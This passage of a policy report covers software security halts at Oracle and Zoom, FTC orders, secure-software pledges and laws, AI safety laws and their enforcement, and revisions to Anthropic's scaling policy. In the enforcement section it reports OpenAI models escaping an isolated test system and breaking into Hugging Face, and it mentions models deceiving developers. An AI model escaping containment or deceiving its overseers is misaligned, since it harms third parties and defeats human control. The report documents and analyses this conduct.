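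Java had a sandbox from the start, but it worked differently from Reader's. Untrusted programs ran in the same process as Java itself, and Java's own code restricted what they could do. A mistake in any of many library functions could let a program turn off those restrictions. In Reader X, Windows enforced the main restrictions from outside the process, so a mistake in the PDF-reading code did not remove them.

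In April 2013 Mark Reinhold, Oracle's chief Java architect, announced that Java 8 would miss its September release date because engineers had moved to security work. ADTmag's *Oracle* (2013) noted that some features had already missed their January deadline. Oracle was also checking new code more closely. Reinhold wrote that security "always takes priority over developing new features", nearly the same rule Bill Gates had given Microsoft.

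Reinhold explained why other ways of keeping the date would not work. Lambda, the main new feature, was a shorter way of writing functions, and it was about three months late. Releasing Java 8 without it would delay Lambda until 2016, and he thought few people would adopt the release. Cutting testing time would risk design mistakes that millions of programmers would have to live with for years. Dropping the smaller features would not free enough engineers. A delay of a little over three months would have put the release in December, which he considered a bad month for major software, so he aimed for early 2014.

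Java 8 came out in March 2014, about six months late. Security work caused only part of the delay. Lambda was also complicated, and some of the delay came from avoiding a December release. Oracle was able to wait because companies with years of Java code could not easily switch to another language over a six-month delay.

### Browser defaults and old copies of Java

While engineers were repairing Java, Oracle and the browser makers were making it harder for attackers to reach through the browser. In January 2013 Oracle changed the plug-in's default setting so that users had to approve any program without a digital signature from a known publisher before it ran. A year later Oracle began blocking most of these programs. Chrome stopped supporting the plug-in in 2015 and Firefox in 2017, and Oracle left it out of Java 11 in 2018.

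Attacks through new Java flaws became much rarer. The Java zero-day that researchers caught attackers using in July 2015 was the first in about two years. The repairs and the new defaults came at nearly the same time, so their effects are hard to separate, but the defaults probably mattered more because a blocked program cannot exploit any flaw, known or unknown. The defaults did not protect Java on servers, and in early 2018 criminals were using a flaw in WebLogic, Oracle's server software for Java programs, to install cryptocurrency miners.

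Oracle was meanwhile neglecting a simpler problem, the old versions of Java that its updates left behind. Java was on more than 850 million personal computers, and Oracle told users that installing its updates would keep their computers "safe and secure". But each update removed only the most recent earlier version. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, charged that the promise was deceptive (FTC, 2015). In its complaint, quoted in ADTmag's *Oracle Settles with FTC over Deceptive Java Security* (2016), the FTC called it a foreseeable risk that attackers would target the old copies with exploit kits, which are ready-made packages of attacks on known flaws.

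Someone could therefore install every update immediately and still have a vulnerable copy of Java. Oracle had known since 2011 that the updates were inadequate, according to the FTC. An internal document from that year called the update mechanism "not aggressive enough or simply not working". Oracle did not change it until August 2014, sixteen months after Reinhold announced that security came before new features. A count of flaws fixed in the latest version would not have shown that updated computers could still have vulnerable copies.

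Under the settlement, Oracle had to warn people about old versions during an update and offer to remove them. It paid no fine, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2015), though each violation of the order could cost it up to $16,000.

### Zoom's 90-day halt

Zoom had at most about 10 million meeting participants a day in December 2019 and more than 200 million in March 2020, as the pandemic closed offices and schools. Strangers began to break into meetings, which people called "Zoombombing", and researchers and journalists found problems in the software. Reuters (2020) reported that SpaceX had banned its employees from using Zoom. Zoom had also advertised end-to-end encryption, which only the people in a meeting can decode, but its own servers held the keys. Windows Central's *Zoom apologizes over security and privacy issues* quotes a statement in which the company admitted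 that its use of the term differed from the accepted one.

On 1 April 2020 Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, apologized to users and stopped work on new features for 90 days, except those for privacy, safety or security. He made seven promises. The table shows the status that Zoom (2020) reported for each on 1 July.

| Promise | Status after 90 days |
|---|---|
| Halt other features and move all engineers to security, safety and privacy | Done; Zoom released more than 100 features during the period |
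| Review new uses of the product with outside experts | Done with a long list of firms, advisers and nonprofits |
| Publish a report on requests for users' data | Not published; promised for later in the year |
| Improve the program that rewards outsiders for reporting flaws | New central database and a new manager; still hiring engineers |
| Set up a council of security chiefs from other organizations | 36 members, who had met four times |
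| Hire testers to attack the product with inside knowledge of it | Three firms engaged |
| Hold a weekly public briefing | 13 held |

By its own account, Zoom did most of what it promised. But these are nearly all measures of activity, and the report does not give the number of serious flaws the three firms found or how many remained. TechRadar's *Zoom confirms it missed this major security milestone* pointed out that Zoom had not published its promised report on data requests, which would have told outsiders more than its other promises about how Zoom treated their information.

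Zoom also hired Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, as an adviser in April. Jason Lee, who had run security operations at Salesforce, became chief information security officer on 29 June, the day before the halt ended. Lee reported to the chief operating officer, according to Zoom (2020).

Zoom took longer than the halt to deliver the end-to-end encryption it had once advertised. It bought the encryption company Keybase in May, and Keybase's engineers built the new system. Zoom at first planned to offer it only to paying customers, but in June, under pressure from Congress and the public, it agreed to offer it to everyone, Grant (2020) reported in *Zoom to offer all users full encryption, bending to pressure*. The feature arrived on 26 October. In an ordinary meeting, Zoom's server creates the encryption key and sends it to the participants. With the new option, the host's computer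 creates the key and distributes it in a form that the server cannot read, according to Zoom (2020). Morris (2020) warned in *How to turn on Zoom’s new end-to-end encryption* that the option disabled several popular features and was off by default, so people had to know to turn it on.

### Why Zoom could stop for 90 days

Zoom's halt lasted a month longer than Microsoft's 2002 halt, and its customers could leave much more easily than Microsoft's could. Many paid nothing or had month-to-month contracts. Microsoft, Cisco and others offered similar products, so a school that lost confidence in Zoom could hold its next class on another service. Zoom therefore had a strong commercial reason to deal with the complaints quickly, which Microsoft lacked when its cloud customers learned of the 2023 break-in.

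The halt did not visibly hurt Zoom. Daily participants passed 300 million in April, and by late 2020 Zoom had nearly four times as many customers with ten or more employees as a year earlier. People wanted the product it already had, and a few months without new features made little difference to them. The case is good evidence that a company can halt briefly during rapid growth when its customers care about security, but weaker evidence that a company could do so while losing customers to a rival with better features.

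### The FTC order against Zoom

The FTC announced its own settlement with Zoom in November 2020. Besides the false encryption claims, it alleged that Zoom had kept some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days after saying it would store them securely when the meeting ended. Another charge concerned ZoomOpener, a program Zoom had secretly installed on 3.8 million Macs. Apple's Safari browser had begun to ask users before a web link could open another program, and ZoomOpener bypassed this prompt. Zoom had deliberately weakened a security feature to save people one click when joining a meeting. ZoomOpener also stayed on the computer after a user deleted Zoom, and could reinstall it. Apple removed ZoomOpener through an automatic update in July 2019.

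The order lasts 20 years, according to FTC (2020). Zoom must review all new software for security flaws, scan its internal network every quarter and report certain data breaches. An outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or reject, must examine its security program at the start and then every two years. A senior manager must certify each year that Zoom is complying. False statements to the assessor would violate the order, and each violation could cost Zoom up to $43,280.

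The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two and finalized it by the same margin in January 2021. Rohit Chopra, who dissented, objected that Zoom had gained customers through deception and would pay nothing, while the small businesses that had relied on its claims would get no help. The majority answered that a tougher settlement would probably have required long litigation. Chopra was right that the order did little to punish Zoom, but its main advantage is that it will apply long after the publicity has ended. At Microsoft and Google, managers lost interest in unfinished security work and nobody outside could make them continue. Zoom's managers have to answer to an assessor until about 2041, although the order does not require Zoom to publish what the assessor finds.

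### Zoom's later flaws

Silvanovich (2022), of Google's Project Zero, examined Zoom in 2021 and found that its meeting-server software lacked ASLR, a memory-randomizing defense that Windows had offered since Vista. Zoom turned it on in November 2021, about 17 months after the halt in which three firms had reviewed its entire platform. Either the reviewers missed a basic gap or Zoom did not act on their finding. The missing defense is stronger evidence against Zoom's program than another vulnerability would be, because finding vulnerabilities depends on how hard people search.

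She also found two memory-safety flaws. In one, Zoom's software read a length from an incoming message and reserved that much memory, then read a second length from the same message and copied that much text. An attacker could make the second length larger and write past the end of the reserved memory. Coding standards and code review are meant to catch such mistakes. Her fuzzing of the Zoom app's video code caused several crashes, but she could not reproduce them on another person's device because the server dropped malformed video data. Fuzzing the server's own video code found nothing. She did not build a complete attack, though she thought a determined attacker could. Project Zero later found six flaws in Zoom's chat that an attacker could combine to run code on a victim's computer just by sending a message, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click Zoom Bug Allows Code Execution Just by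 Sending a Message*.

In August 2026 the security company A.Security disclosed flaws in Zoom that let anyone in a meeting take over the other participants' devices. Using publicly available AI models and fewer than 20 prompts, it had a working attack within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *A dangerous Zoom screen-sharing bug could have let hackers hijack other devices*. The flaws were in the code for drawing on a shared screen. That code was always active, even if nobody in the meeting used it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Critical 'Zoomsday' flaw enables total device takeover during Zoom calls*. The attack would have been harder if Zoom had left the code off until someone started drawing.

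Zoom fixed the flaws quickly, and MS-ISAC's *A Vulnerability in Zoom Clients Could Allow for Remote Code Execution* (2026) listed no reports of attacks using the main one as of 12 August. Other critical flaws appeared in July and November. Zoom found the July one itself, which is a good sign. Bailey's *CVE-2026-108186* (2026) describes the November one, which let an attacker with no account gain privileges over the network. These flaws show that many serious mistakes survived the halt and the first five years of the FTC order, or entered the code during that time. They don't show that Zoom's software had become less secure, because AI search was turning up flaws everywhere in 2026.

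### The companies nobody wrote about

Microsoft, Google, Adobe, Oracle and Zoom are large, well-known companies that made their security work public, so they are not a random sample. A company that had the same troubles and announced nothing probably left too little of a record to study. The same is probably true of a company that announced a program and let it lapse after a year, since neither the company nor the press had much reason to report the end.

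Counting only well-known programs could badly distort a success rate. Suppose 20 companies start security programs and five succeed. If all five successes become well known but only two of the 15 failures do, a researcher will count five successes in seven, or 71%, when the true rate is 25%.

The sample is also biased in the other direction. Companies usually announce a security push after an embarrassment, so it leaves out those that built secure products without such a push. The Cyber Safety Review Board preferred the login designs of Amazon's and Oracle's clouds to Microsoft's, and neither design came out of a famous halt. Scandals also attract investigators. The public knows what Oracle's staff wrote about the Java updater in 2011 because the FTC brought a case, and other companies may have similar documents that no regulator has asked to see.

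A fairer study would begin with every company whose products attackers exploited in a given year, using a list such as CISA's. It would record which companies then started a security program and follow all of them, including those that did not, for five or ten years.

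## Pledges and laws on secure software and AI safety

Governments have tried to hold companies to their security and safety promises through pledges, purchasing rules and laws, first for software and then for AI. The US government withdrew one of its two main software efforts after less than two years, and the other lost the people who ran it. The new state laws on AI carry penalties, but they mostly require a company to publish a safety policy and follow it, and the company decides what the policy says.

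### The Secure by Design pledge

In May 2024 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, invited software makers to sign a voluntary pledge. The Record lists its seven goals:

1. Expand the use of multi-factor authentication, which adds a second login check.
2. Reduce default passwords.
3. Eliminate broad categories of vulnerabilities.
4. Get more customers to install security patches.
5. Publish a policy for outsiders who want to report vulnerabilities.
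6. Publish detailed reports on vulnerabilities.
7. Give customers the data they need to investigate intrusions.

The last goal would have helped most victims of the 2023 theft of officials' email, because they had not bought the license that included full logs.

Companies that signed CISA's Secure by Design pledge had one year to show progress, according to GovCIO's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA’s Secure-by-Design Pledge*. The number of signers grew from 68 at the start to more than 250, by CISA's count. Jack Cable, who helped lead the effort, told The Record that it had exceeded expectations, though he was judging his own program.

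CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to progress reports written by companies that signed its pledge, including Microsoft, Cloudflare, Fortinet and Citrix's parent company. The companies' reports have no common measure, so they can't be used to count how many companies became more secure. Some describe real changes. For example, Microsoft told customers to turn on multi-factor authentication for their cloud environments by 15 October 2024.

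Cable left CISA in early 2025, and two other leaders of the program, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned that April. CISA now labels its launch announcement as archived content, though this may be routine. The signers had promised a year of work, and the pledge set no deadlines after that.

### Attestation for federal suppliers

The federal government also tried to use its buying power. After the SolarWinds hack, a presidential order in May 2021 led to a rule requiring software suppliers to attest that they followed certain secure-development practices from a framework by NIST, the standards agency. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, issued the rule in September 2022 and approved a standard form in March 2024, MeriTalk reports. If a supplier could not attest, an agency had to ask OMB for an extension to keep using the product, according to Inside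 Government Contracts (2026).

OMB withdrew the rule on 23 January 2026, criticizing the old policy for processes that "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" (quoted in Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda*, 2026). Agencies may still use the form. The government had taken 34 months after the presidential order to produce it, and it was compulsory for 22 months. As Morrison Foerster (2026) pointed out, OMB could end the rule in four paragraphs because it rested on memoranda, not a statute. The administration had already dropped a plan to write the rule into the federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

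Steve Lipner, who helped create Microsoft's SDL and now runs the industry group SAFECode, wrote that the group had not found the attestation especially burdensome. Its main complaint was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. Lipner thought any organization with a mature program would almost certainly pass.

If he is right, the form could identify suppliers with no real program but could not distinguish among the rest. Microsoft could probably have signed it truthfully in early 2023, while its mail system still accepted tokens made with a 2016 key, because the form mainly covered how a company develops software.

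### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union passed a law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers almost any hardware or software that connects to a network and is on sale in the EU, wherever its maker is based. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. itcko's *Cyber Resilience Act* gives the deadlines as 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for the main notification and 14 days for a final report on a vulnerability. The final report on a severe incident is due a month after the 72-hour notification, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

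A manufacturer files once, and the report goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users but need not tell the public. The reports should give regulators a record of which products attackers are exploiting, which is close to an outcome measure. Outside researchers will benefit only if the authorities publish totals.

ENISA's reporting website was not running on 29 June, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *With Reporting Due on 11 September 2026, ENISA's Single Reporting Platform* (2026), and opened on 11 September, the day the reporting duty began. Many companies were probably unprepared. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, a larger share than the year before. Greenbone sells security products and has an interest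 in alarming readers, but two open-source organizations, OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research, produced the survey.

Of the measures here, this law comes closest to a fixed safety standard. Its main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to ship products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates for a stated period. Adobe's decision to leave JavaScript on in Reader would then raise legal as well as commercial questions. Most manufacturers will assess their own products, but some riskier products will need an outside assessor. National authorities can order a product off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

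### International promises on AI

In May 2024, the same month as CISA's pledge, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

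That last promise resembles Gates's rule of 2002, but each company sets its own thresholds, and the commitments provide for no inspector or penalty. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

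The text of the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They must have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use, though the text has less detail on when to do so. They also agree to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves a company considerable room to decline. Governments and companies promise to share warnings about serious incidents.

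The declaration also commits its signers to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so its effect depends on what those authorities require. It sets no shared limits on risk, and the French group CeSIA complained that it was too weak (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). The first list of signers, in *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), had six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, the Dutch government's list had nine companies and nine governments, now including the United Kingdom and Japan. The United States, China, Google and Meta were on neither list.

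Google and Meta had signed a different promise at the White House in late September, along with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it calls for independent audits and internal controls. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes the standards as voluntary. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the first draft, so the companies had a large part in writing their own obligations.

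### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. If a developer changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

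A developer must tell the governor's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. KQED points out that this is different from telling the public. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary without company names.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after industry lobbying. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends the resulting law as a way to collect evidence for later rules. Because AI companies have much of the expertise, the law lets them design their own safeguards and disclose their reasoning, while the state checks their claims.

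From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act applies the same plan to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that every developer of such a model must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also register and publish a safety framework. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1422* (Public.Law) requires these larger developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summaries are useful because a company can do a lot with a powerful model before selling it.

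A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. An earlier text of the law, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), allowed fines of up to $10 million. New York State Senate's *Section 1428* (2026) bars large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, but the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so New Yorkers may never see them.

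Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

### The European code for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must write a framework with its own risk limits and give it to the European Commission's AI Office. It must also send the office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and must normally have outsiders evaluate the model. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

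The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. These powers are broader than those of the American states, although the Office still starts from limits that the company proposed.

| Measure | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Nobody | None | Each company's own |
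| California's SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Each company's own |
| New York's RAISE Act | State oversight office and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Each company's own |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Each company's own limits, within legal duties the office can enforce |
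| Paris Call | Nobody | None | No shared limits; refers to national standards |

### Enforcement so far

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the alleged violation was especially embarrassing because the law required so little. He said a company could adopt any plan and change it as needed, as long as it did not break the plan or lie about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune it was committed to enforcing state law.

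A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated test system during a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. Developers must report losing control of a model only if somebody is killed or injured. They must also report some cases in which a model deceives them, but not if this happens during a test designed to provoke it.

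California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He probably does not need SB 53 to act. In 2025 OpenAI signed a binding agreement with him that required security measures, including a committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The FTC also relied on general law in its orders against Oracle and Zoom.

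By 30 September OpenAI had sent notices about misbehaving models to 100 outside organizations, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report any of these cases unless the case hurt someone or caused a catastrophe.

States are only now hiring the people who would check compliance. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that in February California Attorney General Rob Bonta was still building an AI accountability program. New York's oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit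 to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Cyber Safety Review Board needed months and Microsoft's cooperation to reconstruct one break-in at the company, so a handful of officials will struggle to verify claims about several frontier models a year.

### Whether rules remove the penalty for caution

The main argument for such rules is that a company that delays a release for safety loses customers to rivals that don't. If every company has to do the same testing, rivals don't gain customers by skipping it.

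Here is an example with invented numbers. Two AI developers are each deciding whether to spend an extra month on testing. If both test, each loses $20 million in sales. If only one tests, it loses $200 million and its rival gains $180 million. If neither tests, their sales don't change. Each developer is therefore $200 million better off skipping the test, whatever the other does. A promise to test doesn't change that incentive, but a law does if the expected fine for skipping is above $200 million.

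The fines in the American laws are far below that. A company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in $1 million in under an hour and $3 million in less than three hours. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $300 million, which would be enough only if the chance of paying it were above two-thirds. A company that violates these laws may also lose customers or face lawsuits. An order to withdraw a model would cost it much more than any of these fines, so the power to issue such an order is probably the AI Office's most important one.

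A law that holds each company to its own policy can also put companies with stricter policies at a disadvantage. A developer with a strict framework must delay a risky model, even if a rival with a looser framework can legally release a similar one. The law can also discourage strict promises, because a company can be fined much more easily for breaking a precise commitment than a vague one. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, since customers, employees and reporters can compare them. It also makes it harder for a company to drop a promise quietly, as Microsoft did when it paused its key rotation for two years. But only a minimum standard for all developers would remove the advantage of promising less. Governor Kathy Hochul has said New York could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", which would be a step toward such a standard.

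There isn't yet enough evidence from the software rules to settle the argument, because CISA's pledge was voluntary, the attestation rule was compulsory too briefly to judge its effect, and the main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act have not begun. Those duties will apply to every company that sells in the EU, so manufacturers won't be able to legally win European customers by skipping the required security work.

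### Paperwork, outdated definitions and large firms

OMB's complaint about the attestation rule applies to any law that requires documents. A company can write an excellent framework and still run its tests badly, just as Zoom completed most of its 90-day promises and still lacked a basic memory defense. But OMB's claim that the form took money away from real security is hard to reconcile with Lipner's account that companies with mature programs already produced most of the evidence. The form was more likely to be uninformative than harmful. The AI laws are open to the same criticism, though the RAISE Act penalizes a company for failing to do what it promised in its framework.

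There is better evidence for the objection that laws lag behind the technology. The Hugging Face break-in happened less than seven months after SB 53 took effect, and it fell outside the law's definition of an incident. New York's definition also requires death or injury in cases of lost control, so the break-in would probably have fallen outside it too. Both laws identify frontier models by the computing power used to train them, but a later model trained with less may be just as dangerous. When Newsom vetoed the earlier bill, he similarly warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

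The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty should go out of date more slowly, because it begins when attackers exploit a flaw, whatever the product is and however they found the flaw. An AI law could require a report whenever a model gets into somebody else's computer without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

Whether rules favor large firms depends on how governments write them. California and New York put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller rivals avoid most of the cost of complying. But a young company with plenty of investors and few sales could train a very capable model without having to publish a framework. The Cyber Resilience Act covers firms of all sizes, although it spares small ones from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. A large company with a security team can meet the Act's requirements much more easily than a firm of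 ten people.

Lipner's remark that mature programs would pass easily also implies that the attestation rule was most burdensome for suppliers without such programs, many of them probably small. Ending the rule may not have helped them much. Morrison Foerster expects more uncertainty for sellers now that each agency decides what to ask for. A small supplier may find it harder to answer five different questionnaires than to sign one standard form.

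## Safety commitments at Anthropic and OpenAI under competition

California and New York hold AI developers to the safety policies they publish, so the effect of these laws depends on what the policies require and how easily a company can change them. Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that require them to hold back a sufficiently dangerous model until they have better safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. The promise had never forced it to pause. OpenAI gave one of its safety teams much less computing power than it had promised, according to people who knew the team's work. But it paused some training in the summer of 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems.

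### Anthropic's original rules

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the policy required Anthropic to have certain safeguards in place before continuing. Anthropic (2023) arranged these rules in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put its models of the time at ASL-2 because they could give some information about weapons, but too unreliably to be of much use. A model would need the stricter ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe compared with what people could already do using search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested its ability to copy itself and survive without human help.

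Under the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic could train an ASL-3 model further only after protecting its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. It could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously dangerous help from it.

A model's abilities grow during training, so Anthropic needed to notice the danger in advance. It promised to test its models every time their "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests would trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, so a model that just missed triggering one test could grow fourfold before the next and still not be dangerous. If a test triggered before the protections against theft were ready, Anthropic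 had to stop training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls this commitment to pause perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy ruled out using other companies' models as an excuse, because the fact that they pose a danger "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". But the policy also said Anthropic might loosen the restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was about to use AI to cause a global catastrophe. The board could also amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of the company's directors. Anthropic could therefore always change its promise, although nothing in this first version suggested that ordinary commercial competition would be a reason to do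 so.

### Early revisions

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance after a year and published four shortfalls, which are still on the policy's web page (Anthropic (2026)). It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out standard ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step. Another set of tests could not establish the sixfold safety margin.

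Anthropic judged that these lapses had put no one at more than minimal risk, which is plausible for a three-day delay. Publishing such small failures is also a good sign. But the October 2024 version of the policy relaxed two of the rules that Anthropic had not met. It extended the testing interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led to rushed tests, and dropped the fixed safety margin, because nobody could yet measure it reliably. Both reasons are sensible, but the second means that the original method for stopping in time depended on a measurement Anthropic could not make.

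The October 2024 version also added a footnote under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. That went against the 2023 footnote, in which Anthropic had refused to treat other companies' models as an excuse.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next safety level, ASL-4, before training any model that needed ASL-3 safeguards. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records the change and gives the reason, which is that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. The entry for the same date on the policy's web page lists only a new commitment to reconsider the thresholds from time to time. Anthropic activated ASL-3 two months later, so it dropped the ASL-4 commitment shortly before it would have had to meet it.

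On 14 May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required the company to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological weapons came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to that risk. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic again made the change just before the standard came into use.

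### ASL-3 in practice

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards later that month. The most important were classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop more accurate classifiers and that the whole standard was feasible at reasonable cost, though it gives no figure.

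Anthropic sometimes applied safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is the best evidence that its policy changed what it did. But the safeguards were ready when Anthropic wanted to release its models, so these cases don't show whether it would have held back a finished model for six months while rivals sold theirs.

### The withdrawal of the promise to pause

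The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole document. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one list of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the second list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

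Anthropic's recommendations for all developers and its plans for itself differ most for the most capable models, those that could do or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that not even a government-backed attacker or a malicious chief executive could use it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic plans research on stronger security, central logs of all critical AI development, systematic tests of the model's behavior, and public reports. The recommendation sets a level of safety to reach, while most of Anthropic's own plan is a list of work to do. In software security terms, Anthropic has moved from something like an outcome measure toward activity measures.

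Anthropic gave three reasons. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

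Another reason was that the US government had come to care more about competitiveness than about AI safety. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest security requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that protection against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought that would defeat their purpose.

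These reasons rest on an argument about competition: if a careful developer stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards determine the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but changed the policy because it expected it to happen.

The argument has some force, because a pause by Anthropic alone might only let another developer build the dangerous model first. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. A firm promise can also put pressure on rivals. Anthropic itself reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy.

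### When Anthropic would still delay a model

The 2026 policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving highly capable models. The first applies when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It must then show that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as long as necessary while it keeps its lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, has contained the risk. It must then match their safety before continuing.

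Neither duty applies if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is when competition is most dangerous. The conditions are also hard to verify, because companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack this information and have to use its judgment.

The table compares the original policy with the version of July 2026.

| Subject | September 2023 | July 2026 |
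|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | Must delay only in the two situations above |
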